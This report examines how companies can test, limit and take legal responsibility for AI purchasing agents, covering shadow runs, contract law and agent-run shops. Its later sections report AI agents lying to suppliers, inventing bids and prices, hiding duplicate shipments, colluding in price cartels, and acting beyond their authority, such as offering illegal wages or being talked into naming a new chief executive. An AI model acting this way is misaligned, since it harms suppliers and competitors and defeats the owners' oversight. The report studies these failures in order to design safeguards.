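Before an agent places any orders, a company can run it in shadow mode. Each requisition goes to both the agent and a buyer. The agent records what it would order without seeing the buyer's choice, the buyer places the real order, and somebody investigates the differences. The company can test the agent on $20,000 orders long before it would let the agent place one, and can see which orders the agent would have escalated.

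The comparison measures disagreement, not error. The buyer may be wrong, or the two may agree because both misread the same part number. When the buyer chooses differently, the company also never learns how the agent's choice would have turned out, such as whether a cheaper supplier's parts would have arrived on time.

Shadow runs also hide mistakes that build on each other. Suppose the agent would have ordered 20 bearings when the factory needed 40. In a shadow run, the human buyer orders 40, so the agent makes its next decision with enough stock. Working alone, it would face a shortage that it had caused and might not correctly diagnose. Shadow runs also involve no real payments, so they cannot show whether the agent would pay twice when a payment system fails to reply.

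*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* makes the general point that good analysis by an agent does not show that it can execute decisions alone. The World Economic Forum recommends testing in a copy of the company's systems, where the agent can act without irreversible effects. Such tests would reveal some of the errors that shadow running misses, but the copy cannot fully reproduce real conditions, and an agent may behave deceptively during an evaluation.

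No published study appears to have measured how well shadow results predict a purchasing agent's later errors. Until one does, shadow running is better for rejecting bad agents than for approving good ones. An agent that does well in shadow could move on to small live orders, where each mistake would cost little.

### Earned authority or a fixed ceiling?

Many people who write about governing agents think an agent should earn its authority. The World Economic Forum would expand that authority only when the evidence supports the change and the agent has been stable in live use. Contributors from 13 countries to a scientific meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 similarly thought that companies can relax approval requirements as agents prove reliable. They also wanted human oversight to depend on how risky and reversible each action is.

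Zhang and Zhang accept gradual promotion but object to letting a good record raise the ceiling on an agent's authority, partly because the agent often helps produce the evidence for its own promotion, such as test results and logs. In their model, the company fixes the ceiling when it grants the authority, and the record determines only how much of that authority the agent may use. Raising the ceiling requires a new decision by the person who granted the authority. They prove that the ceiling holds under stated assumptions but report no experiments.

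Taneja and Weber's software never lets 13 of its 33 classes of action become automatic, including changing access rights and deleting code repositories. These actions are irreversible, so a clean record is not enough to justify automating them.

The statistics support earned authority for small, frequent purchases but not for large, rare ones. An agent can show within a week that it is good enough for $200 orders, and a company that kept reviewing every order after that, at $40 per review, would be wasting money. A company that says its agent earned a $20,000 cap in six months is relying on something other than the agent's record with purchases of that size.

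The consequences of an error are not a sufficient guide to an agent's authority on their own either. Under the same $5,000 cap, an agent that gets 0.1% of its orders wrong loses at most $5 per order on average, while one that gets 5% wrong could lose $250. The cap limits the damage from both agents but does not show which is more reliable, although 59 orders without an error would be enough to rule out a 5% error rate. Choosing the cap is also difficult because, as Zhang and Zhang acknowledge, a high one gives little protection and a low one interrupts useful work.

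Requiring a person to approve every increase in an agent's authority does not make up for limited evidence. After 30 orders without an error, a manager can conclude only that the agent's error rate is probably below 10%. Approval is still useful because the manager may know that the company plans to change models next month, and because it makes clear who is responsible for the decision.

The manufacturer may do better by reducing the cost of mistakes than by waiting for a longer record. If it applies the $5,000 cap only to goods that suppliers take back for a 20% fee, a wrong order costs $1,000. The agent then needs 75 clean orders instead of 375, which takes 15 weeks at five a week. For parts that a supplier cuts to order, the cap could stay at a few hundred dollars no matter how good the agent's record is.

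## Who is bound when an agent exceeds its limits

Suppose the manufacturer's agent orders $40,000 of bearings from an existing supplier. The policy service should have stopped the order at the $5,000 cap, but somebody entered a wrong setting during an update, and the supplier ships before anyone notices. The manufacturer usually can't refuse to pay just because its agent exceeded the cap, unless the supplier knew about the cap or should have realised that something was wrong.

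### Authority in the law of human agents

Employees were exceeding their purchasing limits long before software agents were. A buyer's actual authority covers what the company has expressly or implicitly told them they may do. If the purchasing manager sets a limit of $5,000, the buyer has no actual authority to place a $40,000 order.

An order that exceeds the buyer's limits may still bind the company through apparent authority, which exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the buyer has authority because of something the company said or did. Giving the buyer a job title and a company email address can be enough, and so can paying for earlier orders of a similar size. The company then has to honour the contract and take up the breach of its limits with the buyer.

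A supplier cannot rely on apparent authority if it knew about the limit or ignored obvious warning signs. The agent's own assurance isn't enough, because the supplier's belief that the agent had authority has to come from the company's conduct. But a company that discovers an unauthorised order and keeps the goods normally ratifies the order, meaning it accepts the contract after the fact.

These rules do not apply directly to software, because a legal agent must be a person or an organisation. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) says that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. This probably makes the manufacturer's position worse, because an instrument has no authority to exceed, so a court could treat the $40,000 order as the manufacturer's own. Courts may still borrow ideas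 from apparent authority, since the supplier receives the same order from the same account whether a person or a program sent it.

The law can treat a software vendor as an agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which Dickinson Wright describes, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a vendor of AI hiring software had acted as employers' agent. That case concerns discrimination and does not make a vendor responsible for its customers' purchases.

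### Contracts that no person has read

The main US statute on automated contracts is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model text for states to enact. Every state except New York has done so, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, as it appears in the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), lets two parties' "electronic agents" (automated software) form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. In New York, the federal E-SIGN Act leads to a similar result if the software's action is legally attributable to the company.

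The manufacturer therefore cannot escape the order by proving that nobody saw it. But the Act does not settle whether the manufacturer must pay. According to a commentary published by the Alaska Legislature, the Act is not a general contracting statute and leaves the ordinary rules of contract in place.

Under those rules, refusing the bearings may cost the manufacturer much less than $40,000. If the manufacturer wrongly rejects them and the supplier resells them for $34,000, the supplier can normally claim the $6,000 difference plus the cost of reselling. If the manufacturer accepts the bearings, it owes the full price.

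The Act offers some relief for errors, but mainly to people who deal with machines. An individual who mistypes an order on a website can cancel it if the site gave no chance to correct the error, provided they report it promptly and do not benefit from the goods. A company whose software makes the mistake has no equivalent right.

### The UN Model Law and unexpected actions

The UN trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Like the US text, it has no force until a legislature enacts it, and no country appears to have done so yet. The Commonwealth has drafted its own model law to help members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

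Article 7 of the Model Law, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with an explanatory guide, covers attribution, or whose action an automated order is. The parties may agree on a procedure for deciding this. Otherwise, the order is attributed to the person who used the system to place it, and the guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the bearings case, all of these point to the manufacturer, and a surprising result alone does not change the attribution.

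Article 8, which countries may leave out, offers a limited escape. The supplier may not rely on the order if two conditions hold:

- The manufacturer could not reasonably have expected the agent's action.
- The supplier knew, or should have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it.

The article covers programming errors and interference by outsiders as well as systems that work as designed, so it might cover an order caused by a hidden instruction in a catalogue page. The parties can agree to a different rule.

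The manufacturer could have trouble meeting the first condition. If its tests showed that the agent misreads the quantity in one order in 200, it could reasonably have expected a wrong quantity sooner or later. Skipping the tests would not necessarily help, because the condition depends on what the manufacturer could reasonably have expected rather than what it did expect.

The second condition depends on the history between the two companies. If the manufacturer usually buys 40 bearings for $1,200, an order for 1,333 ought to prompt the supplier to call. If it buys $30,000 of bearings from the same supplier every quarter, an order for $40,000 looks normal, and the supplier has no reason to suspect a failed check.

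### Trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal considered how the law of mistake applies to automated contracts in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the orders that kept its market active. In April 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, and Quoine's exchange had fewer orders as a result.

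The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who were trading with borrowed money might be unable to repay it. To close their positions, it bought ether, a cryptocurrency, at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software fell back on a price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

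The majority held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible. A warning on its website said it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the judges found no term that entitled it to do so.

Quoine also argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 should not profit from it. No one at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge mattered. Because both sides' software was deterministic, the judges looked at what B2C2's programmer knew. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and whether he set it to take advantage of such a mistake. Anything that he or others running the software learned before the trades would also count.

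The answer was no. B2C2's programmer had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened. He learned of Quoine's faulty program only after the trades.

The majority also distinguished a mistake about a contract's terms from a mistake about the surrounding circumstances. The exchange's software had accepted the stated price on the customers' behalf, and the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. The manufacturer's $40,000 order is similar. It states the quantity and price that the agent chose, and the company's mistake was to assume that its own spending check would work.

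One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that he would have allowed a court to set aside a contract when the mistake would be obvious to a reasonable person. This seems fairer when a price is 250 times too high, since it stops a seller from keeping a windfall just because nobody was watching. It would help the manufacturer less, because a large order at an ordinary price is not obviously a mistake.

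The majority's test is also hard to apply to an AI agent, because a language model may respond differently to the same request on different days, and no programmer chose the 1,333 bearings. A court might instead examine what the people who configured and ran the agent knew. When drafting the Model Law, UNCITRAL considered a rule about a party's state of mind but left the question to judges.

### A chatbot's promise and a shopping agent

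*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund.

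Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The customer, Moffatt, received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

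The claim was for negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving false information), so the tribunal did not decide whether the chatbot had formed a contract. A link to the correct policy did not protect Air Canada, and a notice about spending caps may likewise not protect the manufacturer if it is on a page that suppliers never open. A business supplier might have to read more carefully than a bereaved customer, but a court could reasonably ask why the manufacturer did not simply tell the supplier about the caps.

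No ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle who pays when an AI agent overspends. The closest is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2026. Perplexity's web browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products off the site, and sued under a federal anti-hacking law. In March, a lower court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site.

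The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission. "Whoever" means a person, and the judges considered the assistant a tool. The user's own browser communicated with Amazon, so the user was the one accessing the site. The ruling might have been different if Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon directly.

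The decision fits the general view that software acts for its user, but it concerns computer access, not contracts. The judges explicitly declined to create a new legal regime for AI agents. A website can still ban agents in its terms of service, so the manufacturer should check suppliers' terms before its agent uses their online shops.

### Telling suppliers about the limits

Whether the manufacturer can refuse the $40,000 order depends largely on what the supplier knew and what the two companies had agreed. The likely outcomes under US law are as follows.

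| Circumstances | Can the manufacturer refuse to pay? |
|---|---|
| The supplier knew nothing about the cap, and the order looked normal | Probably not |
| The supplier saw that the order was 33 times the usual size and shipped without asking | Perhaps, if it knew or should have known of a mistake |
| The supplier had agreed that orders above $5,000 need a manager's confirmation | Probably |
| The manufacturer found the error but decided to keep the bearings | No |

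The easiest precaution is to write to each supplier before the agent starts buying. The letter would identify the agent's account and state that its orders above a certain amount are invalid unless a named manager confirms them. A supplier that ignored the letter could hardly claim that it reasonably relied on an unconfirmed $40,000 order.

To keep suppliers from pricing just below the real cap of $5,000, the manufacturer could give them a higher figure, say $10,000. It would then have little protection against unauthorised orders between the two amounts, but orders above $10,000 would need confirmation.

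A signed agreement is stronger than a letter because the supplier accepts the rule rather than just being told about it. The agreement could make any automated order above $10,000 void until a manager confirms it, and state that this rule overrides the supplier's standard terms. The manufacturer also has to follow the rule, because if it regularly pays for large unconfirmed orders, the supplier can argue that the manufacturer has given up its right to object.

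The two companies could also agree that the supplier's software will query any order above the limit. Section 10 of the US Act applies when parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If one party follows the procedure and the other does not, the first can avoid an erroneous order that the second would have caught by following it. The manufacturer might then be able to cancel the bearings order if the supplier had switched off the query, although a court would first have to accept that an agent's overspending counts as an error under the section.

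**Mandates as evidence.** A signed mandate records what the manufacturer authorised, but AP2 normally hides the payment limits from the supplier, so a mandate does not replace a letter telling the supplier what they are. It is more useful against a payment provider that released money despite a limit it could read. A mandate can also be used against the manufacturer. If a manager confuses cents with dollars and signs a mandate with a budget of $2.5 million, the signature is evidence that the company approved that amount.

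A buyer can usually withdraw an order before the supplier accepts it, but a supplier's software may accept within seconds. The manufacturer could negotiate 24 hours of free cancellation for automated orders above $5,000 and check the day's orders against its spending caps each evening. Routine orders fall below that amount, so they would not be delayed. A manager who approves an urgent large order could waive the cancellation period.

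### How the loss is divided

Suppose the manufacturer has no such agreement, but the supplier takes back all the bearings for a 20% restocking fee of $8,000. Return freight adds $600. Whether the manufacturer can recover the $8,600 from its software vendor depends mostly on the contract between them, since the UN Model Law leaves such claims to other law.

Vendors' standard contracts usually limit their liability to the fees the customer has paid and exclude consequential damages (losses that follow indirectly from a failure), according to Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* counts this type of clause on 285 of 352 platforms and describes the one in Anthropic's commercial terms, which caps total liability at 12 months' fees. For services still in testing, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set the limit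 at those fees or $1,000, whichever is less.

If the manufacturer pays its vendor $12,000 a year, a liability cap equal to annual fees would allow it to recover the whole $8,600. A $1,000 cap would leave the manufacturer with at least $7,600 of the loss. The exclusion of consequential damages could matter more. If the agent had failed to order a part and stopped a production line for a day, the vendor would probably argue that the lost production was a consequential loss for which it owed nothing.

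The manufacturer would also have to show that the vendor caused the loss. Foley & Lardner warn that a failure may come from the model, the data, the configuration or a lack of oversight, and that several companies may share the blame. In the bearings case, the model chose an unreasonable quantity, but a wrong setting in the policy service let the order through. If the manufacturer's own staff entered that setting, the vendor has a good defence. The policy service's records are essential to establishing what caused the loss, and they should also show who changed each limit.

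Some terms go further than a cap. Since October 2026, Meta's terms for businesses have made customers "solely responsible" for risks from its AI features, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. Customers who use its business agents must also cover Meta's losses if somebody sues over what those agents do. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that in November OpenAI revised its terms for a new business service so that customers give up certain claims arising from their own agents. These agents mostly answer questions from a business's own customers, but a company buying a purchasing agent should look for similar clauses.

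Suppliers can lose money even when the law is on their side. A small supplier that ships $40,000 of bearings and then waits through a six-month dispute may run short of cash and may not be able to afford to sue a large customer. Zhang notes that small suppliers also lack the bargaining power to renegotiate terms when buyers automate their purchasing.

### Should the deploying company bear all the risk?

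The case for making the deploying company pay is strong when the other party is an innocent supplier. The manufacturer chose to let software buy for it, set the limits and expected to save money. It could have tested the policy service with a $40,000 order before relying on it, while the supplier could not see the cap. UNCITRAL also starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of its output. If companies could disown their agents' bad orders, they would have less reason to supervise them, and suppliers would have to confirm every order by phone.

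Regulators may take a similar view. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa expects responsibility to fall on the people who designed the agent's instructions, granted its authority and controlled the evidence.

Critics object that the deploying company often knows least about why a model fails. The National Law Review makes this point about Meta, which builds and controls the model while its customers bear the consequences. A flaw in a popular model could cause the same bad order at hundreds of companies, and the vendor could fix it once for all of them. A vendor that owes almost nothing for such failures has less financial reason to prevent them.

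A bill in the US Congress would put more responsibility on vendors when AI agents hack into other systems, but it would not cover an unwanted order for bearings. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, in October 2026. According to Dickinson Wright, both the builders of AI agents and the businesses that run them could face civil and criminal liability for such hacking.

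The best arguments against making the deploying company bear the loss concern its vendor, not its supplier. It makes sense for the company to pay an innocent supplier and then recover from the vendor whatever loss the vendor's product caused. But a supplier that noticed the mistake and shipped anyway should not profit from staying silent, because one phone call would have prevented the loss.

Vendors charging $12,000 a year can reasonably reply that they cannot insure every purchase a customer's agent makes. They do not know what the customer buys or how carefully it checks, and higher liability would mean higher prices. Foley & Lardner advise manufacturers to negotiate realistic liability caps, exceptions to the exclusion of consequential damages, and insurance. The manufacturer might get further by asking for a narrow guarantee that a correctly configured $5,000 limit will stop a $40,000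 order, and that the vendor will pay if it does not. A vendor that sells the policy service should be able to promise this, even though no vendor can promise that a language model will always choose the right quantity.

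## What agents have done with money to spend

AI agents have negotiated contracts for large companies, stocked vending machines, and run a shop and a café with real money. They have also run simulated businesses. Most results come from the buyer, the software vendor or the laboratory that ran the experiment, and few include a comparison group.

### Negotiating small contracts

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them have signed standard terms that often nobody negotiated, according to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*. Companies rarely negotiate their many small purchases, called "tail spend", one by one because the staff time can cost more than the discount saves. If a buyer who costs $80 an hour spends eight hours getting 3% off a $20,000 contract, the company pays $640 to save $600.

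Walmart tried software from Pactum, whose chatbot negotiates with suppliers in text. The three-month pilot in Canada involved 89 suppliers and five buyers, and covered things Walmart uses rather than sells, such as shopping carts and fleet services. The reported results are Walmart's own, since DeWitt, who revived the postponed project for Walmart International in January 2021, co-wrote the article that presented them (DeWitt, 2022). The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers invited, against a target of 20%, according to the conference organiser ProcureCon. Pactum later said its software had negotiated with 2,000 Walmart suppliers at once and saved an average of 3%, according to Fox Business (*Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*).

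None of these figures has a comparison group. The 20% target was Walmart's expectation, not the result of human buyers doing the same work. Some suppliers might have given a discount to anyone who asked. It would have been fairer to send a randomly chosen group of suppliers a short email requesting 3% off, and compare the two groups. The pilot also predates ChatGPT by more than a year, so it is better evidence for automated negotiation within limits than for today's agents.

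Pactum's customers set the software's limits before a campaign starts. They can choose different limits for each region, category or business unit, and the software escalates anything outside them, according to Pactum's *Capture savings*. Customers also differ in how much they let the software do alone. Walmart's system agrees replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's logistics centre (CTL). At the shipping company Maersk, a person approves the final agreement.

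Pactum says that Honeywell, one of its newer customers, has run more than 2,500 negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10%. If that means paying after 33 days instead of 30, Honeywell gains about $3 on a $5,000 invoice at 8% interest, at the supplier's expense. Pactum also advertises $55 billion of "spend under management", which is not the amount its software has negotiated.

Negotiating tail spend is a low-risk first use for software. When the chatbot failed to reach agreement with a supplier, Walmart could keep its existing terms. Buying stock is riskier because an agent can leave the company with goods it does not need.

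### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Its limits were in its instructions, which Willison's *Project Vend* quotes. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The vending machine held about 10 of each product and the storeroom about 30, and the agent was not to place orders "excessively larger than this", a limit that software could not enforce without a number for "excessively".

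The first phase, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the agent did some things well, including finding suppliers, but concludes that the company would not hire it to run a vending business. Many of the losses came from sales, as staff talked the agent into discounts and bought tungsten cubes for less than the shop had paid.

For the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent got a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. New instructions made it research prices and delivery times before answering a request. It could also collect payment before ordering. The agent still had no way to pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. Project Vend therefore tells us more about an agent's commercial judgment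 than about what happens when it buys without human review.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as a supervisor whose approval was needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The supervisor refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many.

That trade can easily lose money. Suppose a shop selling $10 items gives ten 20% discounts and one refund a week. Cutting the discounts by 80% saves $16, but tripling the refunds costs another $20. A limit on total revenue given up would have covered discounts, refunds and credits together.

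Weekly losses had largely disappeared by the end of the phase. Anthropic counts the required procedures among its most effective changes and thinks the supervisor may have hindered the shop. These are judgments, because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the same period and staff grew tired of pressing for deals. The supervisor's record does fit Anthropic's view of it. The supervisor and the shop's agent ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Another agent, which made only custom merchandise, was more useful, partly because its job was clearly separate.

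Three incidents from the second phase had little to do with the size of a purchase:

- An engineer proposed fixing a price now for onions to be bought in January. Both agents were ready to agree to a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65, or $260, until a colleague told them that a US law from 1958 bans onion futures.
- After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who had reported it as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to employ anyone.
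- In a vote on the supervisor's name, a staff member convinced Claudius that many colleagues had voted one way. Claudius then announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, and Anthropic's staff had to restore the intended supervisor.

The last incident is the most worrying for a purchasing system, because a false message changed who was in charge. If such a message could make the manufacturer's agent accept a new approver, its escalation rules would offer no protection. The list of approvers therefore belongs in the policy service.

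Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop. The agents started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel*. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the journalists talked the agent into giving away the console, the fish and the rest of its stock. The small starting balance limited the damage, but preventing the giveaways would have required a minimum selling price as well as a limit on purchases.

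### A shop and a café

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that the company had put in charge of seven vending machines at AI companies. In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. It gave Luna, an agent running on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate card to open a shop in San Francisco. Luna's only parameters were to spend less than that amount and make a profit, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna chose the stock, designed the interior and hired two people, but failed to schedule anyone for opening day.

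The company's founders helped with permits and signing the lease. The lease runs for three years at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The payments total $270,000, but an agent that signed such a lease under a $100,000 cap on payments would not breach the cap until the fourteenth month. The full amount of a lease, like that of an order on 30-day terms, has to count against the cap from the start.

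By September Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter found an odd mix of games, books and soap dispensers, and wrote that people still had to approve the agent's decisions. Rent was $7,500 a month, so the falling balance is weak evidence of how well the agent buys. The choice of stock is better evidence, but the judgment that it was odd is one reporter's opinion.

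The Stockholm café's individual orders are better documented. Andon Labs gave Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, a little over $21,000 and told it to run the café profitably. Mona arranged electricity, internet and permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. *The barista is human*, in The New Indian Express, reports that it also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for the tiny café. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on two more orders: 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

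The baristas noticed these mistaken purchases when the goods arrived, and put the worst on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them. A three-way match would have approved them all, because it only checks that the purchase order, receipt and invoice agree.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. In a comment quoted in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), she explained that once an old order drops out of the window, the agent no longer takes it into account. That would explain the repeat orders, and perhaps why there was too much bread on some days and none on others. It does not explain the eggs, since the agent could have asked what equipment the kitchen had.

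Within about a month of opening in mid-April, the café had less than $5,000 left, against $5,700 in sales. Landymore attributes the loss to needless supplies, but The New Indian Express reports that much of the money went to one-time setup costs, which is more plausible because supplies such as napkins are cheap. Business did not pick up much. In November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and running the model often cost as much as the day's revenue or more (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

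Neither business was compared with a similar one run by a person. Many new cafés lose money, so the accounts alone can't show whether a person would have done better with the same budget.

### A simulated year of vending

Simulations make comparison easier because every model faces the same conditions. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries run late, and trusted suppliers go out of business. The test ends early if the agent cannot pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The agent's score is its bank balance at the end.

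Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports scores from September 2026. The table also lists what is known about each model's honesty.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Made up supplier bids |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and hid duplicate shipments |
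| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Made up past prices and refused customers' refunds |

The best models of late 2025 and early 2026 now look weak. Gemini 3 Pro ended with just under $5,500 and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000. Models still have a lot of room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, about four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. That estimate does not come from people playing the game.

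The score leaves out the cost of running the model. A simulated year cost $810 with GPT-6 Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these costs shrinks Astra's lead over Sol from about $1,090 to about $380. Scores also vary between runs, so small gaps between models mean little.

The older models' mistakes were easier to recognise. In one run, GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving the details of its order, and the supplier turned out to have closed. The model also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. The three-way match, which blocks payment before delivery, would have prevented the loss to the closed supplier, and a comparison with market prices would have caught the overpriced soda.

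The newer models negotiate harder, and some of them lie. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused. The rival matched the false price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made up the number.

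A spending cap cannot catch this, because the lie makes the order cheaper. The 26% discount on the soda would look like excellent negotiation in a savings report. The supplier bears the loss, and the company may be held responsible for a false statement made in its name. Suppliers already have doubts about automated negotiation. Those trying to win new business often suspect that buyers want their bids only to push down an existing supplier's price, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*.

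The test's instructions probably encourage lying, since they tell the agent that it will be judged solely on its bank balance. A company could tell its agent to be honest as well as to save money. But an agent rewarded for savings has a similar incentive to lie, so the manufacturer should not rely on that instruction alone. Its software could hold any email that mentions another supplier's price unless the figure matches a quote on file. GPT-6 Astra made the most profit without lying, which suggests that such a rule need not be expensive.

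### When agents deal with each other

Vending-Bench Arena has several agents compete at the same location. In a July 2026 test, three models could email each other under pseudonyms and soon began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, though it still lied to suppliers.

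The upgrade removed one serious fault but left another. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* rightly cautions that the simulation does not prove the model would behave this way in a live business, but the result gives the manufacturer something to test for. Purchasing agents could also collude, by agreeing with a competitor's agent on the most they will pay for steel. Every order would stay under its spending cap, but the companies could still face a competition case. The simplest protection is to block the agent from contacting competitors.

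In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market Microsoft released in 2025, agents acting for customers ordered from agents acting for businesses. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. The models also chose less well as the market grew. The models tested are now old, but a purchasing system can easily guard against the bias towards first offers by holding all quotes until a deadline and then releasing them to the agent together.

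Agents can also cause trouble without exchanging messages. The beer game, a classroom simulation developed at MIT, has a supply chain made up of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each sees only the orders it receives, and deliveries take time. Small changes in demand grow into large swings in orders, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

Suppose customers have been buying 40 bearings a week and suddenly want 80. Each firm passes on the order it receives and adds half of the increase over 40 to rebuild its stock. The retailer orders 100, the wholesaler 130 and the distributor 175, and the factory makes about 243. Production has risen sixfold in response to a doubling of demand. At $30 a bearing, a $5,000 cap would stop only the distributor's order. To make a good decision, the reviewer would have to find out what customers were actually buying.

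John Sterman's 1989 study of the game found that human teams' costs averaged about ten times the achievable minimum, largely because players neglected goods they had ordered but not yet received. Mona's repeat orders look like the same mistake with a different cause. Language models can do better than people at this game. In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (2025), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues reported costs up to 67% lower than those of student teams. This is one of the few results with a human comparison, though the comparison was with students in a simulation rather than professional planners.

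### Which limits would have helped

No ordinary manufacturer or retailer appears to have published a comparable list of its purchasing agent's wrong orders, and companies have reason to keep such lists private. Most of the documented failures were reported by people who were looking for them.

| Failure | How people found it | Would the manufacturer's caps have stopped it? | A rule that might have |
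|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves | Staff saw the deliveries | No | Compare each order with stock, usage and open orders |
| Eggs for a kitchen with no stove | Staff could not use them | No | A list of approved items |
| The onion contract | A colleague knew the law | No | Escalate any new type of contract |
| Stock given away in the newsroom | The reporters did it on purpose | No | A minimum selling price |
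| Payment to a supplier that had closed | Researchers examined the run | No, but they would have limited the loss | Pay only after delivery |
| False quotes to suppliers | Researchers compared emails with the agent's records | No | Check quoted prices against the file |
| Price cartels | Researchers read the agents' messages | No | Block contact with competitors |

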